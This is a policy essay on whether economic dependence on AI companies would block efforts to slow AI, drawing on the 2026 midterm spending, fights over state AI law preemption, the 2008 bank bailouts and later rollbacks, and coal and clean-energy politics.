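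The other side also had mixed results. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican member of the House, and he lost to Manny Rutinel, whom another committee focused on AI regulation had supported in the primary. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he then lost (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

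These results shouldn't be read as a vote on AI, because party seems to have mattered more than AI policy. Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and Texas that night, so Graham might have lost even with no AI money behind her. Most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost.

### Why a high win rate proves little

Committees can produce an impressive record by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Suppose a committee backs 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and five who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect 19 + 2.5 = 21.5 wins out of 25, a success rate of 86%.

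Leading the Future copied the methods of Fairshake, the crypto industry's political network, and shares a strategist with it. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Donating to a certain winner can still help the donor by rewarding an ally or making a new one. The effect would then be on the legislator's later votes, which a count of election results can't measure.

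Two Ohio elections give a rough indication of how much the money matters in a close race. Crypto committees spent about $40 million on the state's 2024 Senate race, mostly to defeat the Democrat Sherrod Brown, and he lost. In 2026 they spent $64 million to keep him from returning, but he won. He had a different opponent and a better year for his party, so the two results don't isolate the effect of the spending. The economist Steven Levitt (1994) made a more careful comparison, using House elections in which the same two candidates had faced each other more than once. An extra $100,000 of campaign spending, in 1990 dollars, was associated with a gain of less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. Spending may matter more in a primary, where many voters have never heard of the candidates and can't choose by party.

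Lobbying is hard to evaluate for a different reason, which is that companies lobby most when they are in danger. Nvidia lobbied hardest in a year when the government was restricting its exports, so a researcher who only compared spending with outcomes might conclude that lobbying causes restrictions.

The economist Karam Kang (2016) tried to get around this by modeling how companies decided to lobby for and against energy bills in Congress. She estimated that lobbying changed a bill's chance of passing only very slightly but still earned an average return of more than 130%, because the bills were worth so much to the companies. If AI lobbying works the same way, it is worth the money to companies but would offset only a small part of a large rise in public demand to slow AI down.

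### The attempts to bar state AI laws

Many AI companies say that fifty different sets of state rules would be too hard to follow, and they want Congress to replace them with one national law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Opposition to the ban was less widespread than the vote suggests. A compromise had collapsed the night before, and once the ban was sure to fail, even Ted Cruz, its leading Senate supporter, voted to remove it. The Brennan Center (2025) reported that the ban's backers soon signaled they would try again. That autumn, they tried to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill but failed.

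In December 2025 Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on the courts and on how much states want the money. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national law. Leading the Future was still campaigning for such a law at the time of the November elections.

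So the industry persuaded a president but not a majority of legislators, many of whom had heard from governors and state lawmakers in their own party. This failure counts against premise 3, because barring state laws was the main purpose of the largest pro-industry network. But it is weaker evidence about whether the industry could stop a national limit on training, because blocking a bill in one house of Congress is much easier than getting one through both, which the industry's allies must do to override state laws.

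Companies may also do better at weakening laws than at preventing them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after securing changes that the industry preferred. The changes cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million in the legislature's version to $3 million, which would hardly deter a company with billions in revenue.

### Research on how AI companies influence policy

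*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts to examine how regulatory capture might happen. Regulatory capture means that policy comes to serve the industry at the public's expense. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information, such as choosing what to tell regulators about a model, in 9. Most of these methods would not appear in campaign finance records. The counts reflect experts' impressions and don't measure how much any method changed a policy.

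Before American agencies issue a rule, they usually have to invite written comments from the public. Companies know more about AI than regulators do, so they might use their comments to flood agencies with technical material that nobody else can answer. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by extracting the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law.

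This is evidence against one method of capture, and the researchers note that it concerns only public comments. They did not test whether the comments changed any rules, and a company that can arrange a private meeting has less need to write a well-referenced comment. Their data also fit Olson's theory, though they don't discuss this. They excluded more than 10,000 comments as too short to contain much substance, about 80% of them from individuals. Many people cared enough to write to the government about AI, but few had the time or staff to write much.

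### Who else is organized

AI industry money funds both sides of the fight over regulation, though Premise 3 treats the industry as having one set of interests. Anthropic has paid for much of the opposition to Leading the Future, whose second-largest funder is OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave its first $20 million to a group that opposes blocking state AI laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic's growth therefore also gives the side that wants more regulation more money.

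But the disagreement is only about some ways of slowing AI. Public First asks for transparency, safety duties and stronger oversight, not a halt to AI development. Critics suspect that Anthropic supports rules that would suit its own business, as Stigler's theory would predict. The split therefore makes moderate rules more likely, but most of the industry would probably unite against a long ban on training.

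Groups outside the industry can be as well organized as the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because professions and media companies threatened by AI would lobby it for restrictions. Dean Ball, who worked in the Trump White House later that year, proposes instead that private bodies certify AI developers under government supervision. Developers who chose to be certified would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

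Olson's theory helps explain why professions could lobby effectively. A large group can overcome its members' reluctance to contribute if they already pay for an organization for other reasons. Doctors join medical associations for the journals and insurance, and the associations can then spend the dues on lobbying. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, with support from the state's association of social workers. That law slows the use of AI in one occupation but not the training of new models. Professions may typically ask for laws this narrow, because they want to protect their own work and may be happy to use AI for everything else.

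### When the spending becomes the issue

Fairshake's methods worked in 2024 partly because few voters had strong feelings about crypto. Piper (2026) argues in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that these methods don't work for AI. Committees have tried to avoid the problem by leaving AI out of their advertisements. In the Illinois primaries in March 2026, the AI and crypto committees mostly ran messages about opposing Trump and supporting liberal policies, but their involvement still became controversial, according to Fortune (2026). Spending against supporters of regulation also helped pro-regulation groups raise money. Public First Action's organizers credited the backlash for the rise in their donations.

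The industry responded by spending less. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two main networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent.

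This is the reverse of what premise 3 predicts, since the industry grew quickly throughout 2026. White points out that much of Fairshake's influence came from legislators' fear of becoming its next target, and after November they have less reason to be afraid. AI companies may now put more of their money into lobbying, where Culpepper's work on takeover law suggests they would do better.

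## Finance: protected until the crash, regulated after it

Banks gained wealth and influence during a long boom, much as AI companies are doing now. The American and British governments regulated them lightly until 2007, rescued them in 2008, and then passed the strictest banking laws in decades. Regulators are still loosening parts of those laws.

### The boom years

From 1973 to 1985, finance never earned more than 16% of American corporate profits, but in the 2000s its share reached 41%, according to The Atlantic's *The Quiet Coup* (2009). Simon Johnson, who wrote the essay soon after serving as chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, describes a loop much like the entrenchment feedback. Profits gave bankers political influence, officials loosened the rules, and looser rules brought more profits. In 1998, for example, the regulator Brooksley Born tried to supervise credit-default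 swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Other officials blocked her, and Congress later barred agencies from regulating most of these contracts.

Johnson thinks bankers at their peak had little need to buy favors, because officials already believed big banks were good for the country. Many officials had worked on Wall Street or went there afterward. He argues that nobody in Washington had a reason to question the boom while everyone was getting richer.

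His essay makes a case without testing it and can't separate the effect of dependence from that of a sincere belief in free markets. Canada is a counterexample. It also relied on a few large banks, but its regulator made them hold more capital (shareholders' money, which absorbs losses) than international rules required, and none of them failed in 2008.

Britain depended on banks for tax revenue as well as growth. Finance doubled its share of output between 2000 and 2008 and earned about 21% of all trading profits, according to *Tax revenues from the financial sector* by the OBR, the country's official budget forecaster. Tax Journal reported that the sector paid around a quarter of onshore corporation tax before the crisis. Figures from the tax authority, HMRC (2018), show that banks and their staff paid £23.3 billion in tax in 2007–08, roughly 4% of government revenue.

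British politicians encouraged light regulation. In 2005 Tony Blair, then prime minister, complained that respectable companies found the financial regulator a great hindrance. Adair Turner, who later chaired the regulator, told Parliament in 2009 that it would have met strong political pressure if it had been tougher before the crisis.

In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) looked for effects of lobbying on American mortgages. For the years 1999 to 2007, the three IMF economists combined loan records from almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas with federal lobbying reports. The reports list the bills each company lobbied on, so the economists could separate lobbying about mortgage rules from other financial lobbying. They compared lenders operating in the same area in the same year, allowing for differences such as lenders' size and borrowers' income.

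Lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made riskier loans. Their loans were larger than other lenders' by 0.15 times the borrower's yearly income, or $7,500 for someone earning $50,000. The average loan was 1.97 times income. Lobbying on unrelated financial issues was not associated with larger loans. In 2008, more borrowers were behind on payments in the areas where the mortgage lobbyists had expanded fastest. Fewer than 1% of all lenders received rescue money, but those that had lobbied on mortgage rules were about 7 percentage points more likely to get it.

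Igan and her colleagues warn against concluding that lobbying caused the risky lending, since lenders more willing to take risks may have lobbied more. Their finding that 93% of the bills to tighten the rules between 1999 and 2006 never became law is also weak evidence of lobbying's influence, because roughly 95% of all bills in Congress failed in those years.

### How "too big to fail" encourages risk

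A bank is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government would rescue it. When lenders expect a rescue, they stop charging the bank for the risks it takes.

Suppose a bank can invest $100 with a 90% chance of gaining $10 and a 10% chance of losing everything. On average, the investment loses money:

0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $100 = −$1

The bank uses $5 of its shareholders' money and borrows the other $95. Shareholders can lose only their $5, so on average they gain:

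0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $5 = $8.50

Lenders would normally prevent this. To cover the one-in-ten chance of losing $95, they would charge about $10.50 in extra interest, which is more than the bank could gain. But if they expect the government to repay them, they lend cheaply and the bank goes ahead.

A bank can also increase its chance of a rescue by growing, which gives it a reason to merge with other banks. Dependence may therefore protect an industry for years while making both a crash and the regulation that follows it more likely.

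### The panic of 2008

Public anger affected policy even before the worst of the crisis. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns by taking on most of the risk of losses. The Open Markets Institute argues that the backlash against this and later rescues was central to officials' decision to let another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt that September. The officials said they had no legal way to save it. Investors panicked after the bankruptcy, and the Fed rescued the insurer AIG the next day.

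Two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue plan by 228 votes to 205. American share prices fell by almost 9% that day. Four days later the House passed an amended version. Added tax breaks won over some members, but the reversal also shows how fear of economic damage can overcome public hostility.

Even in the panic, some banks had much more power over their governments than others. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke compare the American and British rescues. In October 2008 the US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called in the heads of nine large banks and pressed them all to accept government capital, including those that didn't want it. The healthy banks could have raised money elsewhere, but they couldn't defy regulators in the market where they expected to earn most of their future income.

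The British government also wanted every large bank to take part, but HSBC, which earned most of its revenue abroad, refused, and the plan for the whole industry collapsed. The government was left owning large stakes in the weakest banks, such as Royal Bank of Scotland. Culpepper points out in *The economic footprint of its banks helped the US* that US taxpayers also got a share of the healthy banks' recovery.

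Woll (2016) offers a different explanation for why some countries' banks got better terms. She argues that banks are most powerful when they collectively fail to act, because the government then has to stabilize the economy at its own expense. Denmark's banks were well organized and agreed to pay part of the cost of the national guarantee. The two explanations are compatible, since HSBC's refusal also made collective action harder.

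Culpepper and Reinke's comparison suggests considering where an AI company earns its money as well as its size. American AI companies are more like JPMorgan than HSBC in this respect, so they would have trouble refusing conditions that the US government attached to a rescue, whereas a smaller country would have less to bargain with.

### The laws that followed

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. It required stricter supervision for banks with more than $50 billion in assets, including yearly stress tests. In these tests, regulators estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Large banks also had to plan how they would be shut down in an orderly way if they failed. The Act moved many private derivatives trades into clearing houses, limited banks' speculation with their own money, and created an agency to protect borrowers.

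Britain taxed bankers' bonuses in 2009–10 and introduced a yearly levy on banks' balance sheets in 2011. A 2013 law required the largest banks to put ordinary deposits and payments into a company separate from their investment banking by 2019, so that trading losses would not endanger people's savings.

These laws came after the panic had ended but before voters lost interest. Johnson argued that big banks gained political strength during the panic because governments feared the next failure even more than the last. Governments could safely confront the banks only after stabilizing them.

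Legislators also chose rules that made banks safer over limits that would have made them smaller. In May 2010 the US Senate rejected a cap on the size of the largest banks by 61 votes to 33. The four largest had grown during the crisis, three of them by buying failing rivals with the government's encouragement.

Dependence on an industry can be a reason to regulate it. In 2008 Royal Bank of Scotland's balance sheet was larger than Britain's yearly GDP, so another failure on that scale could have overwhelmed the public finances. HMRC figures show that banks' corporation tax payments had also fallen from £7.3 billion in 2006–07 to £1.3 billion in 2011–12. Ministers who needed the industry had good reason to make it less likely to collapse. A government that depends on AI might also support safety rules to prevent an accident that could destroy public trust, while still opposing limits on growth.

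A crash in AI shares would not necessarily lead to laws against dangerous AI. The 2010 laws addressed the practices that people blamed for the 2008 crash. If AI companies fail because they borrowed too much, the obvious response would be to regulate their borrowing and accounting. After technology shares collapsed in 2000–02, Congress tightened accounting rules in response to frauds at Enron and WorldCom but left the internet largely alone.

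Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator argues in an interview, *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), that lawmakers should draft technology laws before a crash because rushed laws will be inadequate. Drafting early could also help advocates of AI safety rules, but they would still need to persuade legislators that the rules were relevant to the crash.

### How long the backlash lasted

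Congress passed its first major rollback of Dodd-Frank in May 2018, almost eight years after passing the original law. The new law raised the asset threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Senate approved it 67 to 31, with votes from both parties.

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold, when it failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Fed partly blamed its looser approach to banks of that size. That July, regulators proposed raising the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16%. Banks campaigned against the proposal, partly through television advertisements, and regulators never adopted it. The public backlash was much weaker than after 2008, perhaps because the government had protected depositors and most voters lost nothing.

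Regulators have loosened more rules since. In November 2025 they relaxed a limit on the largest banks' borrowing. In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to average stress test results over two years and to seek public comments each year on its test models and scenarios (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes capital requirements less erratic, but a bank that knows the scenarios in advance may be able to arrange its business to pass the test.

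The Fed is also preparing to finalize new capital rules for large banks and may adjust its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks want the thresholds for stricter rules to rise with the economy. Fixed thresholds cover more companies every year as an industry grows, without any new vote. An AI law that applied above a set amount of computing power would work the same way, so the industry could weaken it just by getting the threshold raised.

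British governments have also retreated. They began cutting the bank levy's rate in 2016 and stopped charging it on banks' overseas business in 2021. Its yearly receipts have fallen from a peak of £3.4 billion to £1.3 billion, according to HMRC's *PAYE and corporate tax receipts from the banking sector (2025)*. In 2023 the government cut an extra tax on bank profits from 8% to 3%, but it raised the main corporation tax rate from 19% to 25% at the same time, so the combined rate on bank profits rose by 1 percentage point.

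Much of the post-crisis system survives. Large American banks still take stress tests and hold far more capital than they did in 2007, and large British banks still keep deposits in separate companies. Finance suggests that strong AI rules may last for most of a decade before legislators seriously weaken them, and that agencies can keep loosening the details long after that. But finance is only one case, and AI rules might lose support sooner if no accident reminded people why the rules existed.

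### How AI companies differ from banks

Banks hold money that other people need immediately. If a large bank closed without a rescue, employers might be unable to pay wages and other banks might lose access to their funds. AI companies don't take deposits or run the payment system. The Open Markets Institute argues that a failing AI company could therefore go through ordinary bankruptcy, in which a court can keep the business running while settling its debts.

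Cloud computing is the closest equivalent to payments, because hospitals, airports and governments rely on it every day. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted all three. But a data center can keep running after its owner goes bankrupt, and the largest cloud companies have other profitable businesses. Customers of a failed model developer could often switch to a competitor, or a new owner could keep running its models.

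A government order to shut down a model would be more disruptive than bankruptcy in that it would remove the service itself. Businesses could find it hard to switch if the order covered every model of similar ability. So the Open Markets Institute's argument that AI companies can fail safely doesn't show that governments could halt AI use with little disruption.

Banks also borrow much more relative to their size than the biggest technology companies do. At the end of 2007 Lehman had about $30 of assets for every $1 of shareholders' money, so a fall of little more than 3% in the value of its assets could wipe out its shareholders. Some data center projects, however, like Meta's Hyperion, rely mostly on debt. Because chips lose value so quickly, lenders to these projects can't wait for prices to recover.

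Bank failures spread faster, too. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day. Nobody can demand immediate repayment of a ten-year loan to a data center, so losses on AI debt could take months or years to spread. Still, a handful of buyers account for much of the market, so one company's trouble could eventually reach pension funds and insurers, as AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* warns.

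These differences should make a sudden panic less likely and give officials more time to choose a response. They also weaken the threat that persuaded the House to change its vote in 2008.

### The dispute over rescuing AI companies

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal backstop, saying that a guarantee would make it cheaper to finance AI infrastructure. Borrowing would cost less because taxpayers would take on some of the lenders' risk, as with a bank that is too big to fail. Within hours she said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its own commitments. Sam Altman added that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

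David Sacks opposed a bailout, arguing that the US had at least five major developers of advanced models and that if one failed, others would take its place. This is a good argument against rescuing a single company, but it doesn't cover a crash that hits all of them at once. The recession warning Sacks gave later that month was about that kind of crash.

The Open Markets Institute wants governments to reject a rescue in either case. It points out that Nvidia and Alphabet together employ about 230,000 people, fewer than General Motors did in 2008. It recommends letting failing companies go bankrupt and spending public money on workers and businesses elsewhere in the economy.

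The US government has also rescued companies that aren't banks. It spent about $80 billion rescuing General Motors and Chrysler, and in 1971 it rescued Lockheed because the company made weapons. An AI company could make a similar argument about national security. The Open Markets Institute counters that generative AI makes too many mistakes for military use, but this objection will weaken if models keep improving.

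The Institute's most worrying precedent is Silicon Valley Bank. Nearly 90% of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies and investors. After a weekend of pressure from some of them, regulators guaranteed every deposit. The Institute argues that the bank's failure posed no real risk to the system and that the guarantee was a favor to well-connected people. But regulators feared that customers would flee other regional banks, and one of them, First Republic, did fail seven weeks later.

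People on both the left and the right now oppose an AI rescue. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue that Barack Obama's presidency suffered because voters thought he had saved bankers and abandoned everyone else. In November, their organization, the Revolving Door Project, repeated its call for Democrats to rule out a rescue (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). The conservative outlet The Blaze complains in *When the AI bubble bursts, guess who pays* that taxpayers carry the risk while private companies keep the profits.

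Such promises would reduce risky lending only if lenders believed them. In 2008 officials let Lehman fail and rescued AIG a day later, so lenders have reason to doubt what politicians say before a crisis. Still, lenders don't seem to be counting on a rescue. In late 2025 the price of insuring Oracle's debt reached its highest level since 2009, which would make little sense if investors expected the government to repay that debt.

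### A rescue is different from a refusal to regulate

"Too big to fail" and "too important to regulate" are separate claims. A rescue spends public money on a company in trouble, which voters notice and usually resent. Leaving an industry unregulated costs the government nothing at first, and voters may not notice until something goes wrong. A politician can easily oppose both rescues and regulation, as Sacks largely did in 2025. Strong opposition to an AI bailout is therefore weak evidence that Congress would pass a law to slow AI down.

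AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun through tax credits, government investments and help with exports. This blurs the difference between a bailout and a subsidy. The support does speed up AI development, but the companies receiving it are not collapsing, and most governments subsidize industries they want to grow.

A rescue can make regulation easier. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, it forced out the chief executive and took a majority of the shares. That May, General Motors, Chrysler and other carmakers accepted tougher national fuel-economy standards, after years of fighting similar rules. A government that rescued an AI developer could demand safety tests or limits on training in return. If it let the developer go bankrupt instead, a court would try to get the best price for the company's models and chips,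 and the highest bidder might be less careful with them than the original owner.

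## Fossil fuels and tobacco: brakes on industries that fund governments

Governments have spent decades trying to reduce the use of coal, oil and cigarettes while collecting money from all three. These policies are a closer parallel to brakes on AI than most bank rules are, because they are meant to shrink an industry rather than make it safer.

*The Fiscal Implications of the US Transition away from Fossil Fuels* (Raimi, Grubert and colleagues, 2023) estimates that fossil fuels brought American governments roughly $138 billion a year in the late 2010s. Almost two-thirds came from taxes on gasoline and diesel, which drivers pay everywhere. The rest depends more on where companies dig and drill. According to Resources for the Future's *More than Just Jobs*, fossil fuels supply 59% of the revenue that Wyoming's state and local governments raise themselves, compared with 7% in Texas. Nationally,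 governments receive more from fossil fuel extraction ($37 billion a year) than the industry's workers do ($31 billion in 2020).

### Carbon lock-in

Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, tried to explain why companies kept ignoring equipment that would cut both their emissions and their costs. He argued that equipment, institutions and habits had developed together around fossil fuels, and that each helped keep the others in place.

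Cars are one of his main examples. In 1885 the gasoline engine looked less promising than steam or electricity because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But gasoline was a cheap by-product of making kerosene, and steam cars lost a source of water when towns closed their horse troughs. As manufacturers sold more gasoline cars, they learned to make them better and more cheaply. Filling stations and repair schools followed. Cement makers, rubber companies and motoring clubs lobbied for roads, and governments built them. People then chose homes and jobs they could reach only by car, so they wanted more roads.

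The way companies financed investment strengthened the pattern. Between 1952 and 1995, American companies paid for nearly 90% of their investment out of their own cash flow, so profits from an established technology mostly went back into it.

Unruh describes lock-in as persistent but not permanent. His account is a narrative without a formal model, and it explains stability better than change. Seto, Davis and colleagues add in *Carbon Lock-In* that energy is especially prone to lock-in because power stations and pipelines are so expensive and last so long.

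### A fight between owners

Colgan, Green and Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, offer a theory of how such a system might break down. They see climate politics as a fight between owners of assets that climate policy would devalue, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that warming would devalue, such as beach houses. They count workers' skills as assets, along with property.

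The theory assumes that owners of more valuable assets have more political power, both instrumental and structural. If a carbon tax halves the value of a coal mine, the owner has less money to fight the next tax, and officials have less reason to protect the mine. Delay has the opposite effect, because the mine keeps its value while warming damages beach houses. A win for either side can therefore help it win again.

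Owners fight a policy hardest when it could wipe out something they can't replace. A bank can sell its oil shares in an afternoon, but people in Bełchatów, a Polish town of 60,000, can't easily replace the income they get from coal. The company that runs the mine and power plants there employs 8,000 people, and most other residents depend on it indirectly.

According to Colgan and colleagues, fossil fuel companies made little effort to oppose environmentalists until the mid-1990s, because their economic importance protected them. They mobilized once demand for climate policy grew, and the five largest private oil companies now spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. If AI companies are following the same course, their increased political spending since 2023 may mean they no longer trust officials' fear of a recession to protect them.

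Asset values don't explain everything. Norway is rich in oil but fairly supportive of climate policy. Green writes in her later book, *Existential Politics*, that owners of clean-energy assets remain fewer and politically weaker than fossil fuel owners.

For AI, the owners on the other side would include publishers, illustrators and workers whose skills lose value. An AI catastrophe would threaten everybody's assets, so for the reasons Olson gave, it is hard to organize against. The theory therefore predicts stronger campaigns over jobs, copyright and land than over catastrophic risk.

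### Where dependence protected coal

*For Lawmakers, Boosting Coal Is About Financial Survival* (McKim, 2020) reports that coal supplied 15 to 20% of Wyoming's state taxes in 2020, and that legislators introduced 16 coal-related bills in one session. Dan Zwonitzer, chairman of the House Revenue Committee, cited this revenue as a reason to help the industry. "That's our number one source of income," he said. He was also upset that the state had no plan to replace the revenue, but other legislators considered an income tax impossible.

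The best-known of these bills became a law requiring utilities to consider fitting their coal plants with carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. A legislative committee refused to repeal it in July 2025 (Cowboy State Daily, *Wyoming Won't Repeal Carbon Capture Law As EPA Targets Key Climate Regulation*, 2025). Utilities must also try to sell a coal plant before they retire it (Wyoming Public Media, *Lawmakers eye further carbon capture requirements*, 2023).

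Wyoming also gave up some of the revenue it was trying to protect. It cut its tax on surface-mined coal from 7% to 6.5% in 2022 and to 6% in 2025. Each cut reduced revenue by about $10 million a year. Coal production still fell by 20% between 2021 and the 2025 cut, and the mines lost 632 jobs, according to WyoFile's *Wyoming slashes taxes for coal, sets up a CO2 fund*. Wyoming's dependence on coal had kept it from restricting the industry, but the state couldn't make power companies elsewhere buy the coal. Supporters of the tax cuts say production and jobs might otherwise have fallen further.

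Germany is a clearer case of a government giving up a national brake. In 2015 it proposed a "climate contribution" charge that would have closed many old coal plants. Coal companies lobbied against it, and the government instead paid the owners of some old plants to put them in reserve, as Brauers, Oei and Walk recount in *Comparing coal phase-out pathways*. In 2019 coal supplied 28% of Germany's electricity, compared with 2% of Britain's. In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038 and compensate plant owners.

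Only about 20,000 people worked directly in Germany's lignite industry, which mines the soft brown coal that the country still produces, so the national economy hardly depended on their jobs. But they lived in a few regions and belonged to strong unions, and politicians remembered what had happened to other mining towns. An estimate of AI's share of national GDP could miss this kind of dependence.

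### How Britain gave up coal

Britain closed its last coal power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, on 30 September 2024. Most of the mining jobs had disappeared long before. Coal mines employed more than 700,000 people in the 1950s, fewer than 300,000 by the mid-1970s and fewer than 50,000 by 1990, according to Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*.

Climate policy did not cause those losses. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government stopped supporting mines that lost money and defeated the miners' union in a year-long strike. It wanted weaker unions and a more competitive energy market. Power stations kept running after the mines closed because they could burn imported coal. Brauers and colleagues argue that later governments faced less resistance when they acted against coal power because there were fewer miners.

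| Year | Coal's share of British electricity | What was changing |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 65% | Most mining jobs had gone |
| 2000 | 32% | Companies had built cheaper gas power stations |
| 2012 | Nearly 40% | Gas had become more expensive again |
| 2015 | 22% | Power stations had paid an extra carbon charge since 2013 |
| 2016 | 9% | More old plants had closed under pollution rules |
| 2020 | 1.8% | Wind and solar power had grown |

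The British government announced an end date for coal only in 2015, when coal's share of electricity generation had fallen to 22%. By then the remaining coal plants were old, since Britain had added no coal capacity after 1986. Electricity demand was also falling, and the companies that owned coal plants had begun investing in gas and wind. Some had put up less resistance to earlier rules because they expected carbon capture to keep coal in business, but it never became available at the scale needed.

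The carbon charge still deserves some of the credit, because it took effect when coal supplied more than a third of the country's electricity. Britain's example suggests that it is politically easier for governments to act once jobs have gone and a replacement exists, not that they can act only against industries that are already dying.

This route caused great hardship, and many former mining communities are still poor. Germany spent €295 billion on hard coal subsidies between 1958 and 2008, partly to spare its own miners an abrupt collapse.

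AI companies resemble Britain's coal industry in 2012 more than in 1955, because they have many customers but few workers. The main difference is that millions of households own AI shares, and slowing the industry would immediately cost them money.

### The clean-energy tax credits of 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits for wind and solar power, battery factories and similar projects. No Republican in Congress voted for it (Elliott, *House Republicans’ ‘Big Beautiful Bill’ Might Kill Jobs*). Its supporters used premise 2 as a political strategy, expecting the investment to make the law hard to repeal because Republicans would not want to lose factories in their own districts.

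Most of the money went to Republican districts, as they had hoped. Semafor's *Congress is about to put Biden's climate strategy to the test* reports that companies invested $289 billion in clean energy and related industry between the law's passage and the end of 2024, with 77% going to those districts. The same share of another $524 billion in announced projects was due to go there. *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the Republican districts' share at 85% of the expected investment and 68% of the jobs.

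In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits. By May, 14 of them were still publicly defending them, more than enough to defeat the Republican budget bill that would cut the credits. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Thirteen of the 14 voted for it, and the other missed the vote but had meant to support it, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. Buddy Carter of Georgia voted yes even though his district had seven projects that promised 4,462 jobs.

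Axios' *Clean energy's political test looms now that Trump bill is law* (2025) reports that thirteen Republicans who had voted for the bill then urged the Senate to soften it. The Senate passed its version 51 to 50, and the House accepted it 218 to 214. Only two House Republicans and three Republican senators voted no, pv magazine reported, and they mostly gave other reasons, such as health spending and the national debt. Trump signed the bill on 4 July 2025.

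The law ended the credits for wind and solar projects years early but kept support for some other technologies, including nuclear power, which many Republicans like. The Spokesman-Review cites an estimate by E2, a clean-energy business group, that $132 billion in projects and 120,000 jobs had stopped or were at risk.

Party loyalty is the simplest explanation. David Spence, a law professor who studied the letters, told Inside Climate News that members felt pressure to support whatever Trump and the party's leaders wanted. Many had more to fear from a Republican primary challenger than from a Democrat. The credits were also in the same bill as Trump's tax cuts, so a member couldn't save a battery factory without endangering the rest of the party's program.

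Local investment can still affect votes when party leaders care less about the result. CSIS examined a 2023 House vote on solar tariffs, which would have helped American panel makers and hurt developers that installed imported panels. Each solar factory in a Democrat's district more than doubled the likelihood that she would break with her party and vote for the tariffs, but the number of solar developers in the district had no clear effect.

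The end of the credits is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because clean-energy companies depended on the government more than it depended on them. Ending the credits saved federal money, which Republicans wanted for tax cuts. Most AI investment, by contrast, would continue without a subsidy, and slowing it would usually reduce federal revenue. Clean-energy investment was also smaller than AI investment. The $289 billion works out to about $120 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of GDP, so losing some of it was unlikely to cause a national recession.

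Many of the jobs also did not exist yet. Companies had planned $843 billion of projects since the law passed but had spent only $321 billion by spring 2025, according to figures in an article republished by Portside. Workers are unlikely to blame their representative for the loss of jobs at a factory that was never built. Data centers that have been announced but not built may likewise give AI less political protection than the industry hopes.

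This vote means premise 2 needs a qualification. Officials avoid endangering investment when they expect voters to punish them for it, but they may fear their own party more. If one party made slowing AI part of its identity, its members could vote for brakes that cost their own districts money. If a party's leaders were committed to AI, its members might oppose brakes that most of their voters wanted.

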